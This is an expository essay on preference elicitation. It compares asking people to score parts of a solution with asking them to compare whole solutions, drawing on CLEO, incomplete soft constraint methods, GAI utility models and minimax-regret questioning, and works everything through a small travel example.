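# Comparing complete solutions or scoring parts: two ways to elicit preferences from people

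## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants in enough detail that someone else, usually a program, can choose well for them. The problem comes up whenever options have many parts, as timetables and holidays do. Nobody can read through every combination of flights, hotels and excursions, so a program has to search them using a measure of "best" that matches the person's own.

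The program can get that measure in two broad ways. It can ask the person to score the parts (how good is a central hotel, from 0 to 10?) and add up the scores. Or it can show complete options, ask which is better, and infer the value of the parts from the answers. Researchers who prefer complete options often say that comparing them is easier for the person. That may be right, but it combines several claims that could be true or false separately, and distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

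### A trip with three choices

Suppose a trip involves three yes/no choices: whether to go by train, stay in a central hotel, and hire a car. The answers can be written as three digits in that order, so 110 means train, central hotel, no car. A *complete solution* specifies every choice, and this trip has eight of them. A *partial choice* specifies only one or a few, such as "central hotel with a hire car", which leaves the train undecided.

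Suppose the train is worth 3 to the traveller, the central hotel 4 and the car 2, but having the central hotel and the car together costs 5, perhaps because parking in the centre is miserable. *Utility* is the total value of a complete solution to the person. With 1 for yes and 0 for no:

utility = 3 × train + 4 × centre + 2 × car − 5 × centre × car

| Complete solution | Train | Central hotel | Hire car | Utility |
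|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no | 0 |
| 100 | yes | no | no | 3 |
| 010 | no | yes | no | 4 |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | 7 |
| 001 | no | no | yes | 2 |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | 5 |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | 4 |

The best trip is 110. *Utility loss* is how much worse the recommended solution is than the person's best one. If a program recommends 111, this traveller's utility loss is 3 units out of a possible 7.

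The numbers 3, 4, 2 and −5 are *weights*, the amounts that individual features add to the utility. "Centre and car together" counts as a feature, just as the train does. A *soft constraint* is a condition on a few choices, with a value for meeting or breaking it, and a solution may break it. For example, breaking "Don't combine the central hotel with a car" lowers the utility by 5. A budget limit would normally be a hard constraint, which no acceptable solution may break.

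The −5 is an *interaction*, meaning that the value of one partial choice depends on another. Adding a car to 000 gains 2 units, but adding one to 010 loses 3. A traveller asked for a *local score*, a number for how good a partial choice is, could therefore truthfully answer either 2 or −3 for a hire car. One way to remove this ambiguity is to fix a *reference solution*, a complete solution that supplies the settings of all the other choices. The car then scores 2 if the reference is 000 and −3 if it is 010.

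Interactions can also multiply the number of weights. If every group of choices could have its own weight, the trip would need 7 weights and an option with fifteen yes/no choices would need 32,767. *Generalized additive independence* (GAI) limits this number by assuming that utility is a sum of terms, each depending on a small and possibly overlapping group of choices. The trip satisfies this assumption with two groups, the train alone and the hotel with the car. The second group is worth 0 with neither, 4 with the hotel only, 2 with the car only and 1 with both. If the car also mattered less to someone who had come by train, the train and car would form a third group, overlapping with the second.

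A *whole-solution comparison* is a person's answer when asked which of two complete solutions is better. Shown 110 and 101, the traveller picks 110, by 7 to 5. Both trips include the train, so the program can infer that the centre's weight is larger than the car's, but not by how much.

### The claim and its history

Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015) claim in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* that, in many cases, recognizing a good or bad complete solution "may be much easier than defining local utility functions". They are defending CLEO, a program that shows people pairs of complete solutions and learns weights from their choices. They are arguing against the method in *Elicitation strategies for soft constraint problems with missing preferences* (Gelain, Pini and colleagues, 2010), which asks people for missing local scores. Their example is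 scheduling a set of activities. A person may be able to judge a finished schedule without being able to say how much placing one particular activity before another contributes to it. They add that the local method is even more demanding because it requires a score for each such ordering, not just a ranking.

The claim is hedged ("in many cases", "may be"), and the other side concedes part of it. Gelain and colleagues write that quantitative preferences can be difficult and tedious for a user to provide, and they propose asking for as few as possible.

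The idea is much older than CLEO, and it originally used ratings instead of comparisons. In *Learning solution preferences in constraint problems*, Rossi and Sperduti (1998) considered cases where people find it hard to value each combination of settings inside a constraint but easier to rate some of the solutions. The person rates solutions, and a learning program adjusts the values inside the constraints until the totals match the ratings. In the trip example, the traveller would rate 110 a 7 and 011 a 1, and the program would look for local values that reproduce those ratings.

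Rossi and Sperduti (2001), in *Learning preferences on temporal constraints*, argued that some preferences inherently apply to the whole solution, a reason unrelated to ease. For example, a preference for the entire schedule to finish as early as possible can't be attached to any single pair of activities. A year later, Rossi, Sperduti and colleagues (2002), in *Learning and Solving Soft Temporal Constraints*, returned to ease as the reason, saying that local preferences are sometimes difficult to set and that attaching preferences to complete solutions may be easier.

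The most concrete case in this line of work is activity planning for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Software drafted each day's plan, scientists and engineers judged the draft, and people then adjusted it by hand. In *Constraint-based Temporal Reasoning with Preferences* (2007), Khatib, Morris and colleagues described experts who have trouble writing down their knowledge as local preferences but can immediately recognize a good or bad solution. Most of the experts' preferences came as ratings of whole plans, so Khatib and colleagues proposed learning local preferences from those ratings and starting the next round from a better draft. The case is a good example but a mixed one, because they also wanted engineers to say how long and in what way each instrument should run, which is a preference about parts. Their learning experiments used randomly generated problems, not rover plans.

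Ha and Haddawy (1999), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, make a similar point about films. Most people who have seen two films can say which they liked better, but they may struggle to describe their preferences over directors, leading actors or costume designers. Most wouldn't recognize a costume designer's name, even if they like films with nice costumes. Judging a part could therefore be harder than judging the whole, because a person can respond to the part without having a name for it. But the example depends on the person having seen both films. Ha and Haddawy want comparisons between fictitious outcomes as well as real ones, and a traveller choosing between 110 and 101 has taken neither trip. They have to imagine both from a list of features, which seems much closer to judging the parts, the task that was supposed to be hard.

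The CLEO paper's sentence about schedules already appears, nearly word for word, in Campigotto's thesis (2010), *A Reactive Search Optimization approach to interactive decision making*, but the program in that thesis asked people to *score* complete solutions. Three years later, Campigotto, Passerini and Battiti (2013), in *Joint learning and optimization of unknown combinatorial utility functions*, kept the sentence but replaced the scores with rankings, on the grounds that people find comparing solutions much easier than scoring them. The journal version of CLEO, *Learning Modulo Theories for constructive preference elicitation* (Campigotto, Teso and colleagues, 2021), also uses pairs. The argument for using complete solutions therefore came first, and the argument for comparisons was added later, with its own justification.

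### Four assertions

Taken apart, the case for CLEO over the local method makes four assertions.

The schedule and film examples are meant to illustrate the claim that wholes are easier to judge than parts. Interactions between parts give the claim some support, since the traveller can't score "hire car" without knowing about the hotel, and a complete trip includes that information. But a whole also contains all of its parts, so someone comparing 110 with 001 has three differences to weigh at once, and someone comparing two schedules may have dozens. In CLEO's own scheduling test, five jobs gave 40 possible elementary conditions about which jobs overlap. A person might take in a finished schedule at a glance, or might look at only two or three salient features.

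Campigotto and colleagues believe that most people are more confident saying that they prefer one solution to another than saying how much they prefer it. The same applies to comparing parts of a solution. The traveller could compare a central hotel without a car to a car without a central hotel, with the train held fixed.

*Less must be known beforehand.* The local method of Gelain and colleagues starts with the list of choices and the list of constraints, and only some of the values are missing. For the trip, somebody must already have worked out that hotel and car belong in one constraint. CLEO starts from a catalogue of attributes and has to discover which combinations matter. The 2015 paper gives the example of a house buyer who wants a garden if there is no park nearby. The catalogue for that buyer has eleven attributes, two of them irrelevant. Needing to know less is an advantage mostly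 for whoever sets up the system, and it doesn't follow from asking about complete solutions, since Khatib and colleagues asked for ratings of complete solutions and still took the structure of the constraints as given.

*Inconsistent answers do less harm.* People get tired, lose attention and contradict themselves. The local method guarantees an optimal recommendation only if the scores are accurate. CLEO gives up the guarantee and looks for weights that fit the answers reasonably well, with a penalty for each misfit. Here too the benefit comes from the learning step, not the kind of question. The program in Campigotto's thesis tolerated errors in scores, and comparisons can also cause trouble when they are inconsistent. Suppose the traveller prefers 110 to 101, then 101 to 010, then 010 to 110. No assignment of utilities fits all three answers, so a method that treats every answer as exact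 cannot find one. Ha and Haddawy turn comparisons into exact conditions on the weights, and they leave open which answers to throw out when they conflict.

### Two changes at once

The claims about ease involve two separate choices. The person can judge a part or a whole solution, and can answer with a score or a comparison, which makes four ways of asking.

| | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
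| **Part** | "How good is a central hotel with a hire car, as a number?" Gelain and colleagues | "With the train fixed, which is better: central hotel and no car, or car and no central hotel?" |
| **Whole** | "How good is trip 110, as a number?" Rossi and Sperduti; Khatib and colleagues; Campigotto | "Which is better, trip 110 or trip 101?" Ha and Haddawy; Campigotto and colleagues |

The approach in the top right cell has a long tradition. In classical utility theory, as Ha and Haddawy describe it, the analyst asks people to rank outcomes that differ in only one attribute.

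CLEO asks people to compare complete solutions, while the local method it criticizes asks them to score parts, so the two methods differ in two ways. If people found CLEO's questions easier, the reason could be entirely that they no longer had to give numbers, and judging wholes could make no difference or even make things slightly worse. Separating the two effects requires changing one feature at a time. For example, comparing scores on parts with scores on wholes tests whether wholes help, and switching from scores on wholes to comparisons of wholes tests whether comparisons help.

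The 2015 paper reports no such test on people. It supports the claim with citations and simulations. Campigotto and colleagues cite Guo and Sanner's work on learning preferences from pairwise comparisons to support the assertion that scoring is too demanding for people. They cite no source for the assertion that complete schedules are easier to judge than orderings of two activities.

The closest they come to support is Pu and Chen's point that people often don't know what they want until they see it violated. A traveller doesn't think to mention airports until they see an itinerary with a connection at one they dislike. This seems plausible, but it is a reason to *show* people complete solutions, and a program could do that and then ask about the part that bothered them.

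The simulations can't fill the gap either. A *simulated user* is a program that answers an algorithm's questions from a known utility, often with random errors. In the CLEO experiments, the simulated user computes the utility of both solutions, adds a random error to each, and picks the one with the higher total. The typical size of the error is the same whether a solution has five relevant features or fifteen. So the experiments assume that solutions with more relevant features are no harder to judge, which is a large part of the dispute. They do measure how many comparisons CLEO needs from a user who answers that accurately.

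In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim that comparing pairs of solutions reduces the load on the user, citing a 2007 paper by Conitzer. They also had real people choose between explanations of Sudoku steps, but only to compare two ways of picking the pairs. Nobody had to score the parts of an explanation, so the evaluation doesn't show whether people would have found scoring harder.

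## Asking for local scores: how it works and what it costs

The local method starts with known choices and constraints. Each constraint needs a local score for every combination of its settings. A *missing score* is one the person hasn't given yet, and a *completion* is any way of filling in all the missing scores. Gelain and colleagues call a problem with missing scores an *incomplete soft constraint problem*.

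The aim is to recommend a complete solution without filling in the whole table. A solution is *possibly optimal* if, in at least one completion of the table, no other solution beats it, and *necessarily optimal* if this holds in every completion. There is always a possibly optimal solution, but there may be many. In one example, a travel agency planning a honeymoon has twelve possible trips and six missing scores. Nine of the trips are possibly optimal and none is necessarily optimal, so the agency has to choose which missing scores to ask for.

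### When the worst part decides

Gelain, Pini and colleagues (2009), in *Elicitation strategies for fuzzy constraint problems with missing preferences*, use a rule under which a solution is only as good as its worst part. Local scores run from 0 to 1, and the value of a complete solution is the lowest of its local scores. They recommend the rule for areas that call for caution, such as medicine and space. Suppose the traveller from the earlier example has scored the trip like this:

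| Partial choice | Local score |
|---|---|
| Train | 0.8 |
| No train | 0.5 |
| Central hotel, no car | missing |
| Car, no central hotel | 0.6 |
| Central hotel and car | 0.2 |
| Neither | missing |

The program solves the problem twice. With 0 in both gaps, the best trip is 101 (train and car), worth 0.6. With 1 in both gaps, the best trips are 110 and 100, both worth 0.8, because the train now has the lowest score. The optima differ, so the program asks about a central hotel without a car.

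Suppose the traveller answers 0.9. Trip 110 is now worth 0.8, whatever the remaining missing score is. The pessimistic optimum now equals the optimistic one, 0.8, so the program stops and recommends 110. It never asks about "neither", because no trip that includes the train can be worth more than 0.8. If the traveller had answered 0.7, trip 100 could still have turned out better, and the program would have had to ask about it.

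Waiting until the two optima are equal matters because, if the optimistic optimum is higher, any solution that reaches it must depend on a missing score. If that score turns out to be 0, the solution is worth 0, and another solution, worth at least the pessimistic optimum, is better. This argument requires the pessimistic optimum to be above 0. If it is 0, a necessarily optimal solution can exist even though the optima differ, for example when every solution depends on the same missing score.

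Adding scores, as the first section did with weights, gives different results. After the answer of 0.9, trip 110 would total 1.7, but trip 100 could total anything from 0.8 to 1.8, so the program would have to ask about "neither" after all. The trade-offs also change, because under the worst-part rule a pair of parts scored 0.5 and 0.5 beats a pair scored 0.4 and 1, although the second pair has the higher sum. The worst-part rule also compares a train's score directly with a hotel's, which makes sense only if the traveller uses the same scale for both.

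### Sixteen ways of asking

The simplest version is to solve the problem twice and then ask. The more general scheme mixes questions into a *branch-and-bound* search, which builds a solution one choice at a time and abandons a partial solution as soon as its best-case value can't beat the best complete solution found so far. Three design decisions determine how the questions fit into the search.

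- **Who picks the next setting to try.** The program can pick it, using either the optimistic or the pessimistic scores. Or the person can name their favourite among the remaining settings. A "lazy" user considers only the scores for that choice on its own, while a "smart" user also considers how it fits with the choices already made.
- **What to ask for.** The program can ask for all the missing scores in the solution it is considering, or only for the lowest one, if that is below the scores it already knows.
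- **When to ask.** It can ask after a full search, whenever the search reaches a complete solution, or every time it sets a choice.

Some combinations make no sense. For example, the person can't help steer a search if all the questions come after it ends. Excluding these combinations leaves 16 algorithms. The first comes from an earlier paper by Gelain, Pini and colleagues, *Dealing with Incomplete Preferences in Soft Constraint Problems*. It asks for all the missing scores in a candidate solution after each full search, and never asks about a solution that has no chance of being optimal. Algorithms that ask during the search may ask about such solutions, but they often needed fewer scores in the experiments.

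Two of these options aren't purely local scoring. Naming a favourite setting is a comparison between parts. Asking for the lowest score in a complete solution is close to asking for the solution's overall score, since the two are equal under the worst-part rule. But the person also says which part has the lowest score, so the program can reuse that score for other solutions. The best algorithms in the experiments asked for the lowest score.

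### How much they had to ask

Gelain and colleagues tested the algorithms on random problems, mostly with ten choices of five settings each, and averaged the results over 100 problems per configuration. In a typical configuration, half of the 45 pairs of choices had a constraint between them. Each of those 22 pairs has 25 combinations to score, and the single settings add 50 more scores, for a total of 600. A problem of this size has almost ten million complete solutions.

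The best algorithm without guidance from the user requested the lowest score each time it reached a complete solution. It never needed more than about 10% of the missing scores. When a smart user picked the settings, the figure fell below 5%. A baseline that requested scores at random needed nearly all of them. The best algorithms also found good solutions early, so a user could stop partway and still get a decent recommendation.

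But these percentages count only the scores the person gives. To name the lowest of several missing scores, they have to consider all of them. A complete solution in the 600-score problem involves 32 local scores, so if the table starts empty, the person has to consider 32 scores to report the first one. Gelain and colleagues measure this separately as user effort, the share of missing scores the person has to consider. For the best unguided algorithm, it reached 60%. With an empty table, the person would report up to about 60 scores and consider up to about 360.

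The journal article's conclusion also gives a much lower figure. Gelain and colleagues write there that user effort for the best algorithms doesn't exceed 30%. Their results show less than 30% when 60% of the scores are missing, but up to 60% when all of them are. The higher figure applies to a person who starts with no scores.

The article also tests problems in which the local scores are costs and the program minimizes their sum. These problems allow a fairer comparison with CLEO, which adds weights, and they are much less favourable to the local method. The program needs every cost in a solution to know its total, whereas one low score determines a solution's value under the worst-part rule. The program can still stop asking once the known costs exceed the total for the best solution so far. There are 32 algorithms for this case, because the program can ask for the highest missing cost,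 the lowest, the two in turn, or all of them. The table gives results for problems where every cost is missing.

| How scores combine | Who picks the next setting | Scores given | Scores considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst part decides | Program | about 10% at most | up to 60% |
| Worst part decides | Smart user | under 5% | no improvement on the row above |
| Costs are added | Program | under 50% | 70% or more |
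| Costs are added | Lazy user | 40% | about 60% |
| Costs are added | Smart user | about 30% | almost all |

In the last row, the person reports fewer than a third of the costs but has to work out nearly the whole table. That could help someone who wants to keep their preferences private, one of the reasons Gelain and colleagues give for asking less, but it saves little effort for someone who finds scoring tiring.

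Coarser answers left the person with much less to do. In another test, every partial choice was either acceptable or unacceptable, and the program could ask whether a solution contained anything unacceptable. A "no" filled in all of that solution's missing scores at once. The best algorithm then required the person to consider less than 22% of the missing scores, even when the table started empty.

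No people took part in any of these experiments. The program generated random scores and looked them up when an algorithm requested them. Real preferences usually have more pattern than random scores. Someone who dislikes early meetings probably dislikes them on most days, and a program could use this to ask for fewer scores, which it can't do when the scores are random. The experiments also didn't measure how long people take to produce a score or how accurate their scores are.

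### What the guarantee is worth when answers are wrong

A necessarily optimal solution stays optimal whatever the missing scores turn out to be, but a mistake in the scores already given can make it suboptimal. Suppose the traveller gave 0.9 to a central hotel without a car, but the true score was 0.5. Trip 110 is then worth 0.5, less than the 0.6 of trip 101. The program has already stopped, so it won't detect the mistake.

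Under the worst-part rule, errors in the scores can do only limited damage. If every score the program uses is within *e* of the truth, so is the value of each solution, and the recommended solution is at most 2*e* worse than the best one. Many errors have no effect. For example, any answer from 0.8 upwards would have given trip 110 the same value. Under addition, the errors can add up. With 32 scores per solution, the worst case is a loss of 64*e*, although random errors would partly cancel out.

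Mistakes in guidance are less serious. A smart user who names the wrong favourite misdirects the search and may have to answer more questions, but the final recommendation is still optimal if the scores are right.

Campigotto and colleagues object that the local method can't handle inaccurate or contradictory answers. They are right about inaccuracy. Contradictions are rarer than with comparisons, because each score fills its own place in the table and two such scores usually can't conflict. This has a drawback, since a contradiction reveals that something is wrong. A contradiction can still arise if the traveller says that the lowest score in a trip is 0.6 and later gives another part of the same trip 0.4. The algorithms have no step for deciding which answer to use.

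### Answering with a range

In *Interval-valued Soft Constraint Problems*, Gelain, Pini and colleagues (2010) allow each local score to be a range, so a person who isn't sure whether a hotel deserves 0.5 or 0.9 could answer with the range from 0.5 to 0.9. They treat a missing score as the range from 0 to 1. They suggest that ranges may also suit verbal answers such as "quite high", which different people use for somewhat different numbers.

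Suppose the traveller gives a central hotel without a car a score between 0.5 and 0.9, and still hasn't scored "neither". Trip 110 is now worth between 0.5 and 0.8, trip 101 exactly 0.6, and trip 100 anything from 0 to 0.8. No trip is best in every case. A cautious program would recommend 101, which has the highest guaranteed value. An optimistic one would recommend 110, which ties with 100 for the highest possible value, 0.8, but has a higher guaranteed value.

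So the guarantee changes from "no other solution is better" to "this solution is worth at least 0.6". The weaker guarantee holds despite mistakes as long as the true scores lie within the ranges, but the guaranteed value may be very low. Gelain and colleagues tested the method on random meeting-scheduling problems, by default with twelve meetings and ten time slots. Once more than 40% of the scores were ranges, most problems had no necessarily optimal schedule. The researchers assume that the person has already said all they can or want to say, so their method includes no further questions at that point.

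More detailed ranges wouldn't have helped the cautious or the optimistic program. If the person says "0.1 to 0.5, or else 0.7 to 0.8", both programs use only the 0.1 and the 0.8.

### Giving up the optimum to ask less

Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. Tabakhi, Yeoh and Yokoo (2019), in *Parameterized Heuristics for Incomplete Weighted CSPs with Elicitation Costs*, argue that people won't answer an unlimited number of questions, so their model gives each question a cost and minimizes the total cost of the solution and the questions. The user can also accept a worse solution in return for fewer questions by setting two numbers, *w* and *ε*. The program then abandons a partial solution unless it could lead to a big enough improvement. The solution it returns costs at most *w* times the optimum plus *ε*, so with *w* = 1.1 and *ε* = 0 it costs at most 10%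 more than the optimum. But this bound holds only when questions are free, which is the case the new model was meant to replace.

Zivan, Regev and Yeoh (2024), in *Ex-Ante Constraint Elicitation in Incomplete DCOPs*, think it is a mistake to add the cost of asking questions to the cost of the solution. They study problems in which several programs, each acting for one user, have to agree on a solution. Suppose a program finds a decent hotel after a few questions and a slightly better one after many more. If the extra questions count against the second hotel, the program recommends the first, even though the user has already answered them. Zivan and colleagues instead give each user a fixed budget and let the program choose which questions to spend it on. In simulations with seven users, the old approach produced worse solutions than asking nothing. Two of the new strategies came close to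 the optimum when half the costs were known at the start and the budgets were largest.

Both studies use simulated problems and treat each answer as exact. Neither tests what happens when a user gives a wrong number, and a small budget allows few repeat questions.

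## What a local score means and how scores are put on one scale

The traveller's score for a car is 2 or −3, depending on the hotel, but the local method assumes that each part has one fixed score, whether or not the person has reported it yet.

Suppose a program doesn't account for this and scores each choice separately by changing one thing at a time from the reference solution 000. The train scores 3, the hotel 4 and the car 2. All three scores are positive, so the program recommends 111 and predicts a utility of 9. The true utility of 111 is 4, lower than the 7 for 110.

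Other reference solutions lead to other recommendations. Only the reference's hotel and car settings matter here, because the train adds 3 to any trip.

| Hotel and car in the reference | Score for the hotel | Score for the car | Recommended trip | Predicted utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +4 | +2 | 111 | 9 | 4 |
| Hotel only | +4 | −3 | 110 | 7 | 7 |
| Car only | −1 | +2 | 101 | 5 | 5 |
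| Both | −1 | −3 | 100 | 8 | 3 |

Every score in the table is truthful. In the last row, the traveller correctly reports that giving up either the hotel or the car would help. The program gives up both, although either change alone would have solved the parking problem. In the third row, the predicted utility is exactly right, but the program is stuck on 101 because changing any one part makes that trip worse.

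Gelain and colleagues avoid this mistake by giving the hotel and the car a joint score. That works if the person knows what the joint score is meant to measure, but this becomes unclear when a choice belongs to more than one group.

### The additive and GAI models

Separate scores are enough if utility is a sum with one term per choice. This is the *additive model*:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

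Here x is a complete solution and xᵢ is its setting for choice i. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) describes the additive model as the most widely used and studied preference model. The model mainly requires that people can compare two options without knowing the settings the two share.

This is very convenient for whoever designs the questions. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (Liao, Lall and colleagues, 2025) relies on it to recommend items such as cars with 57 attributes. People see only a few attributes at a time and are told to treat the others as identical, so the hidden attributes contribute the same amount to both sides and cancel out. The hotel wouldn't cancel out for the traveller, who would need to know which hotel it was before deciding whether they wanted a car, even if the hotel was the same either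 way.

The GAI model has one term per group of choices instead:

u(x) = u₁(x_I₁) + u₂(x_I₂) + … + uₘ(x_Iₘ)

Here x_I is the solution's settings for group I. For the trip, the sum is u₁(train) + u₂(hotel, car).

Peter Fishburn, who introduced the model in 1967, showed that it holds exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to the settings within each group. Suppose lottery A gives the traveller an even chance of 000 or 011, and lottery B an even chance of 010 or 001. Both offer a 50% chance of the hotel and a 50% chance of the car, so the additive model implies that the traveller is indifferent between them. But A has an expected utility of 0.5 and B of 3. The GAI model allows for this difference because the chance of getting the hotel and car together is 50% in A and zero in B.

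### Value can move between overlapping groups

Groups often overlap. *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation* (Gonzales and Perny, 2004) gives the example of a meal in which the starter must suit the main course and the main course must suit the wine. The main course belongs to both groups. If the diner likes lamb whatever the starter or wine, the value of lamb could be counted in either group's score.

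Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, show how much trouble this causes. They take three choices and two groups that share the second choice:

u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u₁(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₂, x₃)

Now add any function f(x₂) to the first term and subtract it from the second:

u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = [u₁(x₁, x₂) + f(x₂)] + [u₂(x₂, x₃) − f(x₂)]

The totals stay the same, so both versions describe the same person's preferences, but the local values can change so much that their order reverses. Suppose that, with x₁ fixed, the first term is 10 for one setting of x₂ and 5 for another. If f is −5 for the first setting and 5 for the second, adding it changes the values to 5 and 10.

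The same thing happens to the traveller if a car is worth 1 unit less after a train journey. Utility is now 3 × train + 4 × centre + 2 × car − 5 × centre × car − 1 × train × car. The car belongs to two groups, so its basic value of 2 can go in either.

| Partial choice | Car's value in the hotel group | Car's value in the train group |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel, no car | 4 | 4 |
| Car, no hotel | 2 | 0 |
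| Hotel and car | 1 | −1 |
| Train, no car | 3 | 3 |
| Car, no train | 0 | 2 |
| Train and car | 2 | 4 |

"Neither" is worth 0 in both groups, wherever the car's value is counted. Trip 111 is worth 3 in both versions (1 + 2 in the first and −1 + 4 in the second). But the train scores higher without a car in the first version and higher with one in the second. The traveller can't say which is right, because a car makes a train trip better without the central hotel and worse with it.

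This is a serious problem for the local method when scores are added. Either split would work if the traveller used it consistently, but a request for a number doesn't tell them which split to use. A traveller who counts the car's basic value in both groups will overrate every trip with a car by 2. The simulations by Gelain and colleagues couldn't reveal this mistake, because the program looked up each score in a table that already added up correctly. A later paper, *Minimax Regret Based Elicitation of Generalized Additive Utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007), warns that asking only local questions, without calibrating the groups against each other, risks severely misrepresenting what the person wants.

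### Fixing the neighbours

In Gonzales and Perny's earlier method, the elicitor chooses a reference solution and asks only about gambles between complete solutions that match it in most settings. Complete solutions have definite utilities, so the answers are unambiguous. Gonzales and Perny expect these questions to be easy because few settings vary. Braziunas and Boutilier disagree, arguing that people can't manage complete solutions with more than a handful of attributes. Neither paper tests this on people.

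The 2005 alternative keeps the reference solution but uses only its settings for a group's *neighbours*, the choices outside the group that share some other group with one of its members. In one of the paper's examples, seven choices form five groups: {1, 2, 3, 6}, {1, 2, 7}, {2, 4}, {4, 5} and {5, 6}. The neighbours of {4, 5} are 2 and 6, so a program asking about choices 4 and 5 must fix 2 and 6 at their reference settings but needn't mention 1, 3 or 7.

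Leaving those out is safe because any term that involves choice 4 or 5 contains only these two choices and their neighbours, and the neighbours are fixed. The remaining terms don't involve 4 or 5, so they are the same in every option the person is considering and cancel out.

Next, the program finds the group's best and worst settings with the neighbours fixed, and gives them local values of 1 and 0. For each other setting, the person compares getting it for certain with a gamble that gives the best setting with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The setting's local value is the p at which the person is indifferent between the two.

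With 000 as the reference, the traveller with two overlapping groups has these local values:

| Partial choice | Fixed neighbour | Local value |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel, no car | no train | 1 |
| Car, no hotel | no train | 0.5 |
| Hotel and car | no train | 0.25 |
| Neither | no train | 0 |
| Train and car | no central hotel | 1 |
| Train, no car | no central hotel | 0.75 |
| Car, no train | no central hotel | 0.5 |
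| Neither | no central hotel | 0 |

The 0.5 for a car without the hotel means that, if there is no train, the traveller is indifferent between having only the car and tossing a coin for either the hotel without a car or neither the hotel nor a car. The score is meaningful only together with its reference. If the reference included the train, the same partial choice would have a local value of 0.25.

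### Putting the groups on one scale

Local values run from 0 to 1 in every group, however much the group matters. The original trip, where the train is a group by itself, shows why that isn't enough. Suppose the budget rules out having both the train and the central hotel. The best remaining trip is 101, worth 5, and 010 is next with 4. If the train were worth 1 instead of 3, trip 101 would be worth only 3 and 010 would win. The traveller's local answers would be the same in both cases. (Without the budget limit, the program could ignore the scales for this trip and take the best setting from each group.)

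Setting the scales requires questions about complete solutions. For each group, the program needs the utilities of two complete solutions, one with the group at its best setting and one with it at its worst, with everything else at the reference. Braziunas and Boutilier call these *anchor* outcomes, and m groups have 2m of them. A group's scale is the difference between its two anchor utilities. The additive model requires the same number of questions about complete solutions if each choice counts as a group, so allowing for interactions doesn't add any at this stage.

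For the traveller with overlapping groups, the top anchors are 010 and 101, each worth 4. The bottom anchor is 000 in both cases because the reference trip is also the worst trip. The program therefore needs only two new utilities instead of four, and it can find each one with a gamble between the best trip, 110, and the worst, 000.

The last step is to add up the groups without counting shared choices twice. For two groups, the rule is:

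u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u(x₁, x₂, r₃) + u(r₁, x₂, x₃) − u(r₁, x₂, r₃)

Here r marks a reference setting, and the subtracted term is the value of the shared choice alone. If we start with the hotel group, the hotel and car together contribute 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the value of trip 111. The train group adds 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2, where subtracting 0.5 removes the car's own value. The total is 3, which is the correct value for the trip.

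The separate terms of this sum still shouldn't be read as preferences. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, point out that the terms depend on the order in which the program processes the groups. In one of their examples, total utility never falls when an attribute improves, yet one of the terms falls when both of its attributes improve. They also prove that, if each term involves only one or two attributes, the terms can always be chosen so that none falls when an attribute improves, provided the total never does. But this result requires each attribute to have a fixed order from worse to better, and the traveller's car doesn't have one.

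The method's reliance on gambles is another weakness. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a thesis on these methods, cites strong evidence that people may depart systematically from expected utility, which the method assumes. If the traveller treats a 60% chance as 50%, they will report 0.6 for a car without the hotel instead of 0.5, and repeating the question won't correct the error. Some questions avoid gambles, such as asking how large a change in one attribute makes up for a given change in another, but the person must still name an amount.

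### How many questions it takes

A program rarely needs to know every value exactly. In their 2007 paper, Braziunas and Boutilier ask only yes/no questions, each of which narrows the range of possible utilities. They consider four types of question, shown here for the traveller with overlapping groups.

| | Against another option | Against a gamble |
|---|---|---|
| **Part** | *Local comparison*: "With no train, would you rather have a car and no central hotel, or both?" | *Local bound*: "With no train, would you rather have a car and no central hotel, or a 60% chance of the hotel without a car and otherwise neither?" |
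| **Complete solution** | *Anchor comparison*: "Would you rather have trip 010 or trip 101?" | *Anchor bound*: "Would you rather have trip 010, or a 60% chance of trip 110 and otherwise trip 000?" |

Bound questions fall between scoring and comparing. The person only picks one of two options, but one option contains a number, and the answer puts a limit on a local value or an anchor utility.

To decide what to recommend while some values are still unknown, the program uses *minimax regret*. The *maximum regret* of a solution is the largest utility loss it could cause, given everything the person has said so far:

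maximum regret of x = the largest possible value of u(x′) − u(x), over all allowed solutions x′ and all utilities u that fit the answers

The program recommends the solution with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose every value in the original trip example is known except the value of having the hotel and car together, which could be anything from 0 to 6. Trip 110 is worth 7, and 111 is worth between 3 and 9. Trip 110 could be worth at most 2 less than 111, whereas 111 could be worth as much as 4 less than 110, so the program recommends 110. If the traveller then says they prefer the hotel without a car, 111 can't be worth more than 7. The maximum regret of 110 falls to zero, which makes it necessarily optimal in the sense used by Gelain and colleagues.

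To choose each question, the program compares its current recommendation with the rival that could beat it by the most, then asks about the value that could reduce that gap the most. Braziunas and Boutilier tested this on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations. The model has 13 groups of up to five attributes each, and 378 parameters. They compared six strategies that allowed different types of question, and averaged the results over 20 simulated users with random preferences.

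| Questions allowed | Worst-case regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in under 40 questions | Reached zero |
|---|---|---|
| Local comparisons only | no | no |
| Local bounds, with or without local comparisons | yes | no |
| Local and anchor bounds, with or without local comparisons | yes | yes |

Questions about parts can therefore provide most of the information a program needs, at least in simulation. Forty yes/no questions are few for a model with 378 parameters. But even in the strategies without anchor questions, the program started with upper and lower limits on the anchor utilities, which gave it some information about the scales.

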